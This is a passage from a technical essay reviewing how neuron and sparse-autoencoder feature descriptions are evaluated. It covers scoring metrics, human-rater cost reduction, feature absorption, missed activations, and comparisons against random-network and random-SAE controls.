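The damage should lower the score. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both checks. It must do so on real units from several image and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. The test is lenient because such a small fall counts, and the researchers present the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

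Of the 18 metrics, only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for how strongly an input must fit the description varies. Two more metrics were borderline, and the other 11 failed. The table shows how often the score fell as it should for the real units.

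| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Specificity alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
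| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 100,000 images and the correct description fits exactly those 50. Adding 50 wrong labels lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.95%, which is too little to count, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. When units fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except specificity detects the extra labels in the idealized test. Few units fire that often, and SAEs are designed to avoid such units.

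Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on non-firing inputs. A detection test with 100 texts of each kind measures the same quantity, so the failure also applies to detection scores. As in the earlier example, a small rate of wrongly accepted texts barely changes the score but matters greatly when the feature is rare.

Correlation is a good metric that passes easily on a uniform sample but fails on a top-and-random sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the example above, 25 random images have only a little over a 1% chance of including any of the 50 that are wrongly labeled. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason that descriptions Bills and colleagues scored as excellent did so poorly when Huang and colleagues tested them.

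They also list Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 SAE papers as using top-and-random sampling for their automated scores, which correlated the ranks of the activations rather than their values. Rank correlation with this sampling also failed. Other tests supported Anthropic's comparison of features with neurons, and both were scored by the same lenient method. But the method may have been more lenient toward features, because these metrics are worst at detecting descriptions that are too broad when a unit fires rarely, and SAE features tend to fire more rarely than neurons.

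A metric could pass the missing labels check and still overlook the most likely kind of narrow description. The check deletes labels at random, so about half of the unit's strongest activations lose their labels, and even a sample of top examples will reveal the error. A description written from top examples instead fits the strongest activations and misses the weaker ones. "Bridges" would be such a description for the invented bridge unit, and the top-and-random sample usually missed that problem. For the extra labels check, the researchers did try realistic mistakes, using broader categories instead of random labels, and got essentially the same results.

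A second experiment used units whose meanings were already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, then measured how consistently it ranked correct pairs above wrong ones. A perfect metric would get 1. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Specificity alone got 0.67. These units are easier than most because training gave each of them one meaning, but the result shows that a poor choice of inputs can make an evaluation as unreliable as a poor choice of metric.

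Tests that use newly written text or generated images can also have missing labels, because they treat only the generated inputs as positive when other inputs in the comparison may contain the concept too. Generated inputs may also lack variety. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where most of Paulo's team worked, gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes test sentences about the word "stop" but uses only "don't stop", never "won't stop". Huang and colleagues had partly avoided these problems by using generated sentences only to measure sensitivity and corpus text to measure specificity.

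### Human raters and the whole range of inputs

Correlation over all inputs passes both checks, but it is expensive to measure with human raters because they must judge whether each image fits the description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues calculated in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that having three people label every image in their dataset would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample would cost less, but it would probably contain no images that fit a rare concept.

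They used importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples the informative inputs and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average over images $x$ of the product $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$, where $\bar a$ is the activation and $\bar c$ the concept label, each with its average subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. Images where this product is large matter most. The true labels are unknown in advance, so the researchers had SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, guess them. They then drew each image with a probability $q(x)$ roughly proportional to the size of the estimated product. If $p(x)$ is the probability under uniform sampling, the estimate from $m$ images is

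$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a(x_i)\,\bar c(x_i).$$

The ratio corrects for uneven sampling, so an image that is ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. Top-and-random scoring also oversamples strong activations but without this correction, so its result does not estimate the correlation over all inputs.

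Human errors were the other problem. Raters in a trial were wrong about 13% of the time. If 1% of images contain a concept, a single rater with that error rate would mark about 15 images wrongly for every one marked correctly. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a starting probability $\pi$ that the concept is present. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes and each has an error rate $\eta$, the probability becomes

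$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

With a prior of $\pi = 0.01$, yes votes from two raters raise the probability to only 31%. The same votes would raise it to 98% if SigLIP had given a prior of 0.5.

The researchers estimated that sampling cut the cost by a factor of about 30, and that the treatment of ratings cut it by a further factor of five. The two changes together reduced the cost of scoring 1,000 descriptions over the whole range of inputs from $108,000 to $720, with about the same accuracy.

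The revised version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports a smaller saving from sampling, about 13-fold. Its main experiment uses three raters and 180 images per description instead of two raters and 90 images, and costs about $2.20 per description. According to Papernotes' *Beyond Top Activations*, a summary of the revised paper, the total cost fell from about $90,000 to $2,160. An ordinary research group could still afford this and stop relying on top examples.

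Both versions compare five methods of describing neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.19 in the 2025 version. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 times "dog" plus 1.5 times "cat", but was limited to a single concept here. CLIP-Dissect, which also uses a model trained on images and text, came second with 0.16. The other three all scored close to 0.12, including MAIA, in which a language model runs experiments on a neuron and can generate or edit images to test hypotheses.

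Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations performed best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. The methods that used large language models were sometimes very accurate, but they were less consistent and often produced descriptions that fitted only the strongest activations.

That explanation is plausible, but the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate it. Two of the study's authors had also invented Linear Explanations, and the winning version relied on SigLIP, which the study also used to choose images and interpret the ratings. The revised paper allows a partial check on this, because the researchers also ran the analysis with the same starting probability for every image. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks and was significantly better than three of the other methods, but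 its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

The winning descriptions had a correlation of 0.19, which means they explained less than 4% of the variance in the neurons' behavior. Rater errors account for some of the shortfall. In an automated test without human raters, Linear Explanations with several concepts per neuron reached 0.38 on one of the networks, or about 14% of the variance. All the neurons were from late layers of image classifiers. The researchers expect descriptions written by language models to do better on SAE features, whose top examples should be more representative of the rest.

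## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Top examples don't show the inputs that an SAE feature misses. Oikarinen and colleagues may be right that these examples represent the rest of the feature's firings fairly well, but even a complete list of firings would leave out the misses. Suppose a company wants to use a feature for harmful requests as an alarm. Every example on the feature's page could be a harmful request, and the feature could still miss half of all such requests. Templeton and colleagues found such misses hard to quantify, and several popular scoring methods don't measure them.

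### Writing new text to test a feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity on text written by a language model. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens and collected 15 short snippets on which it fired. They took the ten with the highest activations and sampled the other five at random, favoring stronger activations. They gave the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and asked it for new snippets that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples did. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of ten new snippets on which it fires.

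GPT-4.1-mini received no description of the feature. If a description is too general, a model will write text that lacks what the feature detects, and the feature will seem less reliable than it is. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new text less likely to activate the feature.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets, and features that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own snippets once the surrounding text was removed. Of the remaining features, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these (6%) fired on no more than half of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on at most two in ten.

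The paper calls this "many" features, which seems fair for an SAE of this size. If 82 in 10,000 is typical, the whole SAE has about 8,000 features that look clear but miss at least half of the relevant text. Ten snippets per feature is a small test, but luck can't explain the result, because if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 90%, only about two would score that low. Three of the eight features that scored zero may have done so only because their new snippets began directly with the words meant to activate the feature.

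A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misinterpreted the examples. To check this, human raters compared 102 snippets with a feature's examples, without knowing where each snippet came from. Of these, 62 were new snippets on which a feature with a high interpretability score had failed to fire, 24 were real snippets on which the feature had fired, and 16 were written for other features. The raters found 79% of the 62 missed snippets "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. The text that these features missed therefore looked about as relevant to human readers as the text that activated them. One of the paper's authors helped with the rating, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

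Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Features in wider SAEs were also less sensitive on average. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs trained on two language models, and it remained after they adjusted for how often features fire. The filters removed 51% of the features from the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the widest, which complicates the comparison, but the trend also held with stricter and looser filters. The results provide little evidence about the rarest features or those that need a long context.

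### Why an SAE learns exceptions

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had already identified one cause of missed inputs, which they call feature absorption. It occurs when one concept always implies another. For example, an SAE might have a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for "short". Both should fire on "short", but training penalizes activations, and the penalty is lower if the specific feature fires alone and also represents the first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that does not fire on "Lily" because another feature specializes in that name.

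The argument needs only two features. Let $g$ be the direction for the general concept and $s$ the direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The model's activation vector $x$ is $g$ when only the general concept is present, and $g+s$ when both are. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. The activations of the two features are

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((g-\delta s)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x),$$

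and their decoder directions are $d_1 = g$ and $d_2 = s + \delta g$.

| Input | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Reconstruction $f_1d_1+f_2d_2$ | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concept only, $x=g$ | $1$ | $0$ | $g$ | $1$ |
| Both concepts, $x=g+s$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g+s$ | $2-\delta$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. If the general concept occurs alone with probability $p$ and together with the specific one with probability $q$, the average penalty is proportional to

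$$p + q(2-\delta),$$

which falls as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$ it is lowest, and the general feature is completely silent whenever the specific concept is present. With $p = 20\%$ and $q = 5\%$, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25.

The derivation slightly overstates the effect, because it lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, while many SAEs fix the length of every direction. With lengths fixed at 1, the specific feature would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) to rebuild $g+s$ alone. That is still less total activation than two features firing at 1 each.

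This shows that absorption lowers the training loss, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one implied another, the general concept's feature stopped firing when the specific concept was present, as the derivation predicts. They also found partial absorption. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with both concepts. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67. Absorption also occurred in a variant of the top-k SAE, which has no penalty on activations, because a feature that doesn't fire leaves room for another to fire.

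Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different loss, in which one general direction replaces several specific ones. In their model, $k$ specific concepts are present at once, each of which adds the general direction plus a part of its own of size $\alpha$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$, while a single general feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature is cheaper when

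$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Here, the features that disappear are the specific ones, and the reconstruction gets worse. Zhang and colleagues point out this difference themselves, and their formula doesn't predict when a feature like "starts with S" will fail to activate on a word that starts with S.

### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using words' first letters, because the correct answer is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for the SAE features whose directions best matched the probe's.

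In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, which would mean catching about 68% of such words if it never fired on anything else. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it.

Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as that of feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature did. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the "short"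 feature carries the information about the first letter.

To measure how common this is, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for the letter were silent. They counted a word as a case of absorption if removing one feature hurt the model's answer clearly more than removing any other, and if that feature's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe got right. (If an SAE has one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l, both count as main features, because people can easily find and combine them.)

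Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, where fewer features fire at a time. This agrees with what Tian and colleagues later found for sensitivity in general. Letter features in sparse SAEs tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, while those in denser SAEs tended to have the reverse, so making an SAE less sparse is not a simple cure. No SAE matched the probe.

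The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction and cases where the main feature still fires weakly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, although they say a fairly wide range would also work. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a different token, so removing features from the original token has little effect.

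A later version avoids the last problem. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), the benchmark SAEBench replaces the removal experiment with a check on whether the absorbing features supply a large enough share of the probe's direction, with a threshold of 0.4. This check works in any layer, but it doesn't directly show that the model uses the information the absorbing feature carries. Both versions rely on first letters, and the rates may differ for concepts such as deception, which have no list of right answers.

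### Features just below the cutoff

Besides absorption, a feature in a top-k SAE can go silent because a small change in the input pushes it out of the top $k$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by paraphrasing text and checking which features still fired. On one sentence, a feature ranked 128th, the last active place. On a paraphrase with the same meaning, it ranked 155th and was silent. Among the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

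In SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, the average sensitivity of features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the width made almost no difference.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls with width and rises when more features can fire at once, but the tests differ considerably. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used much narrower SAEs, with at most 12,288 features in this comparison, and measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text. When they quadrupled the width of a larger SAE for Gemma-2-9B and kept $k$ at 64, sensitivity did fall slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. I would not predict an SAE's sensitivity from its width or sparsity alone.

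Reconstruction error can't replace a direct measurement of sensitivity either. The team added a training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the sensitivity of the rarer GPT-2 features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed. The objective did not help on Gemma.

### Neurons driven by an absent concept

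At full absorption, the general feature in the derivation computes $g - s$ before the ReLU, so it responds to the general concept and to the absence of the specific one. Ordinary neurons can have the same structure. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. The simplest such neuron has a positive connection to a detector for one thing and a negative connection to a detector for another.

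Top examples rarely show the concept that suppresses a neuron, because the highest activations come from images that contain the concept that activates it and as little as possible of the one that suppresses it. A random sample of firings will also tend to underrepresent the suppressing concept. Hesse and colleagues therefore look at the lowest activations, measured before the ReLU, which would set the activations of both suppressed and unaffected neurons to zero. Because low activations can reveal suppressing concepts, this may partly explain why the weakly activating references in the two-photograph quiz were informative.

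Researchers pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer of several image classifiers. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. The difference between random and least-activating patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

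These counts are less surprising than they look. The researchers selected the patches for their low activations, and in VGG19 and ResNet-50 they averaged each channel's activation over the image. A patch with a strongly negative response therefore lowers the average even if the response to the rest of the image doesn't change. In a network with many negative weights, we should expect each channel to have some input that lowers its activation.

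In a test of how much this matters for ResNet-50's predictions, pasting in eight patches that suppressed the most important channel changed the predicted category for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal can also change the prediction by adding evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, so suppression alone still affects the predictions, but much less.

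The paper's pictures suggest that these channels help to separate similar categories. For instance, parts of another breed, the Leonberger, suppress one channel that is important for recognizing Border Collies. The researchers say they picked three of the eight least-activating patches by hand for each channel and that the full sets show more concepts, so bottom examples seem as easy to cherry-pick as top ones.

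Overlooking a model's use of absence as evidence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%. The researchers tested only image models and left language models to future work.

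### Is the feature at fault, or its description?

A good reply to much of this evidence is that the feature may be precise and its description too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still got a high automated score. Anyone who tested the feature on every "stop" would conclude that its sensitivity was terrible, when only the description was wrong. According to the paper, this problem is likely to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. That could also explain some of the effect of width.

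*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases of this kind. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but text written from that description didn't activate it at all, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were selected to demonstrate the paper's own method, so they don't show how often a feature stays silent because its description is wrong.

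Tian and colleagues avoid written descriptions, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. GPT-4.1-mini still had to infer the pattern from 15 snippets, and the human raters could have overlooked the same detail. Paraphrasing has a similar weakness because, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, some features may correctly track wording that the paraphrase removes.

One way to tell the two readings apart is to compare texts on which the feature fired with similar texts on which it didn't, look for a narrower rule that fits the difference, and test that rule on new text. If "Dart" predicts both when the feature fires and when it doesn't, the original description was too broad.

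That isn't always enough, because even an absorbed feature has some accurate description, such as "starts with S but isn't 'short'". That description fits the model only if the model makes the same exception. It doesn't for "short", since the probe finds the "starts with S" direction in the model's activations and the removal experiments show that the model uses it. The exception therefore comes from the SAE. If the probe had found nothing on "short", or if removing the direction had made no difference, the narrower description would have been the better account of the model.

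For a top-k SAE, researchers can also check how far below the cutoff the feature was on the texts it missed. If it was only just below, other features probably took the available places. Artificial data removes the ambiguity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known features and measures how reliably each SAE feature detects its closest match, without using descriptions. But a real model's concepts may not be arranged like the artificial ones.

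A harmful request that the feature misses is a problem for the company with the alarm under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If the description is too broad, the company can look for other features that cover the remaining kinds of harmful request. If the feature misses requests because of absorption, those requests may activate features named after something else, as "short" does, and a search for features about harm could easily miss them.

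## Sparse autoencoders compared with random controls

A feature can have an accurate description and fire on nearly every instance of its concept without showing anything about what the model has learned. Text is full of patterns, and a network's activations may preserve some of them even without training. A feature that fires on the word "papers", for instance, might exist only because the word appears often in the text. One control is to train an SAE on an untrained network. If the resulting features fit their descriptions just as well, a good fit isn't evidence that a network has learned anything.

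### Networks with random weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on a one-layer model with ones trained on a random version of it, and automated interpretability scores separated the two quite well. Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol later made the same comparison on larger models and found that the scores often failed to separate them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025; ICLR 2026).

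They trained top-k SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the residual stream of the trained version and of four altered versions. Some of the alterations involve the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 | All weights, at their original values before training | The architecture |
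| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn as Gaussian noise | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | All weights between input and output | The trained vectors for tokens |
| Noise-input control | A fresh random vector each time a token occurs | All the trained weights after the input |

In the noise-input control, "papers" gets a different vector every time it appears, so the SAE has nothing consistent to find.

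Heap and colleagues drew 100 random features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them. Their main score, from fuzzing, measured how well a model separated correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise-input control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained model's. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse than the trained ones, which fits the earlier one-layer result. A sample of 100 features could easily miss a small difference, but the noise-input control shows that the test can detect a large one.

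The features themselves were different. To measure this, the researchers took each feature's top-activating examples and worked out what share $p_t$ of the total activation fell on each token $t$. They then computed the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random networks it stayed lower, and most features seemed to respond to one token or a few.

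The noise-input control had high entropy throughout, but its features fired on nothing describable, so high entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. The interesting features fire on many different tokens and still have a description that predicts when they fire. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained models. An average interpretability score doesn't show whether a model has them, because a feature for the word "papers" is at least as easy to describe.

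The automated descriptions can also hide the difference. One feature from a random network fires on "Stark", and its top examples mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its description is about nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept. Looking at a few features from the trained model wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference either. The paper prints three chosen at random, and one fires on "Security" and another mainly on "Development".

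### How text keeps its structure

A network with random weights can produce tidy features because it still processes the same input in the same way every time. Each token has its own vector, which the network transforms by fixed, though arbitrary, rules.

Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ records how strongly each is present. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

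$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}.$$

$W$ changes the directions but not $z$. For example, if "papers" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and $W$ maps it to $(1, -1)$, then an input containing "papers" at strength 3 becomes $(3, -3)$. An SAE can learn the new direction as easily as the old one.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this argument doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinearity, and the sparse structure seemed to survive. In some of their tests, the outputs were easier to rebuild from a few features than the inputs were. They don't know whether larger random networks mostly preserve the structure of text or also add some of their own. The noise-input control shows that the features depend on consistent token vectors, since without them even trained weights produced no describable features.

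When an SAE finds a "papers" feature in a random network, the network does carry that information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to carry it.

If this explanation is right, random networks should do badly when a property depends on more than the current tokens. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues that fits this prediction. It used transformers that read chess games as lists of moves, where the board position depends on the whole game so far. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the board from SAE features, the score was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. A second score, for how well the best single feature identified each property of the board, was 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for the random one. However, simple classifiers trained on the random model's activations reached 0.89 for whether a player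 could still castle, which correlates with the number of moves played.

### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data, so that they knew which directions an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 features and were set to use 20 at a time, which should have been ideal. They counted a true direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

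In the more realistic version, some true features fired far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which accounts for much of the mismatch. At this experiment's firing rates, the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature.

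That explanation doesn't work for the other version, in which all the features fired equally often. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features (3 of 3,200 in one case). With so many directions in so few dimensions, a combination of wrong ones can evidently give a decent approximation. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features, so the failure is avoidable, but that advantage did not carry over to a real language model.

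For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and trained SAEs with 73,728 features. The researchers restricted either the decoder, which supplies the directions, or the encoder, which determines when each feature fires:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions keep their random starting values. Training can still adjust the encoder, so it can choose when each feature fires.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains freely.
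- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs excite each feature. Training can adjust the firing thresholds and the directions.

In the paper's main results, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features identify a concept, such as the language of a text. In causal editing, the researchers might change the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

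The table gives the results for one SAE design in layer 12, using the better of two random starting points for each control.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

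The 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for causal editing come from different controls. The frozen decoder does well on probing but much worse than the trained SAE on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues say that they compare the trained SAE with the best control for each measure, but a reader of the abstract could easily imagine a single random SAE that performs about as well as the trained one on every measure, and this table contains no such SAE.

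The abstract's claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is also a little strong. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, though the differences were often small. Shi and colleagues treat layer 12 as the informative case because trained SAEs and controls both scored close to 0.5 on causal editing in the other two layers.

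### What training could still change

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying within the permitted distance of a given true feature is less than 1 in $10^{300}$. They conclude that the directions are very unlikely to align with meaningful features. But if $r$ is the starting direction, the constraint allows

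$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$, so $d$ can have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature isn't a good copy of it, but it could be quite useful.

Results under stricter limits partly address this objection. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 with the starting value lowered the maximum similarity that training could reach with an arbitrary target to about 0.31. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-feature probing score to 0.64. Scores on these tests evidently don't depend much on getting the directions right.

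The frozen decoder is also only partly random, because the researchers drew the directions for the version in the table to match the overall spread of the model's real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, but the single-feature probing score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

The interpretability result has a simpler problem, which is that the score depends only on when a feature fires, not on its decoder direction. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its features. The interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle, while the causal-editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A high interpretability score with a frozen decoder therefore shows that the encoder can learn describable firing patterns even when the decoder directions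 are random, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

The frozen encoder is the more demanding control for interpretability, and its result is quite different, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues print a few attractive examples from their controls, with descriptions such as time expressions about future events and deadlines, but they chose these from the best-scoring of 200 random features. Even so, these examples show that an SAE with random parts can yield features that look abstract, which is enough to make a gallery of such features unconvincing.

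Chanin also scored an SAE in which everything was random except a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. Its interpretability score was 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the real SAE and the 0.5 expected from guessing. About two thirds of the real SAE's 0.29 advantage over guessing was therefore available without any learning by the SAE, so comparing it only with guessing would overstate how much of its score reflected what it had learned.

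### Several features together, and a known circuit

The case for trained SAEs looks better when a probe can use several features. In the table above, a probe limited to one feature makes about 10% more errors with the best control than with the trained SAE, and a probe that can use five makes about 34% more. Across all the layers and designs, the best control scored between 3.0% and 7.9% below the trained SAE when probes could use five features. In five of the six comparisons, this gap was wider than with one feature.

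Korznikov and colleagues consider these gaps modest and point out that researchers usually label and steer features one at a time. That is a fair criticism of how people use SAEs. But a dictionary of directions may describe a model well even if many of its features make sense only in groups, and the five-feature result gives some reason to think that training improves the groups.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a more demanding test. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information passes between them, including the two names and their order, so the team had a known target for its edits.

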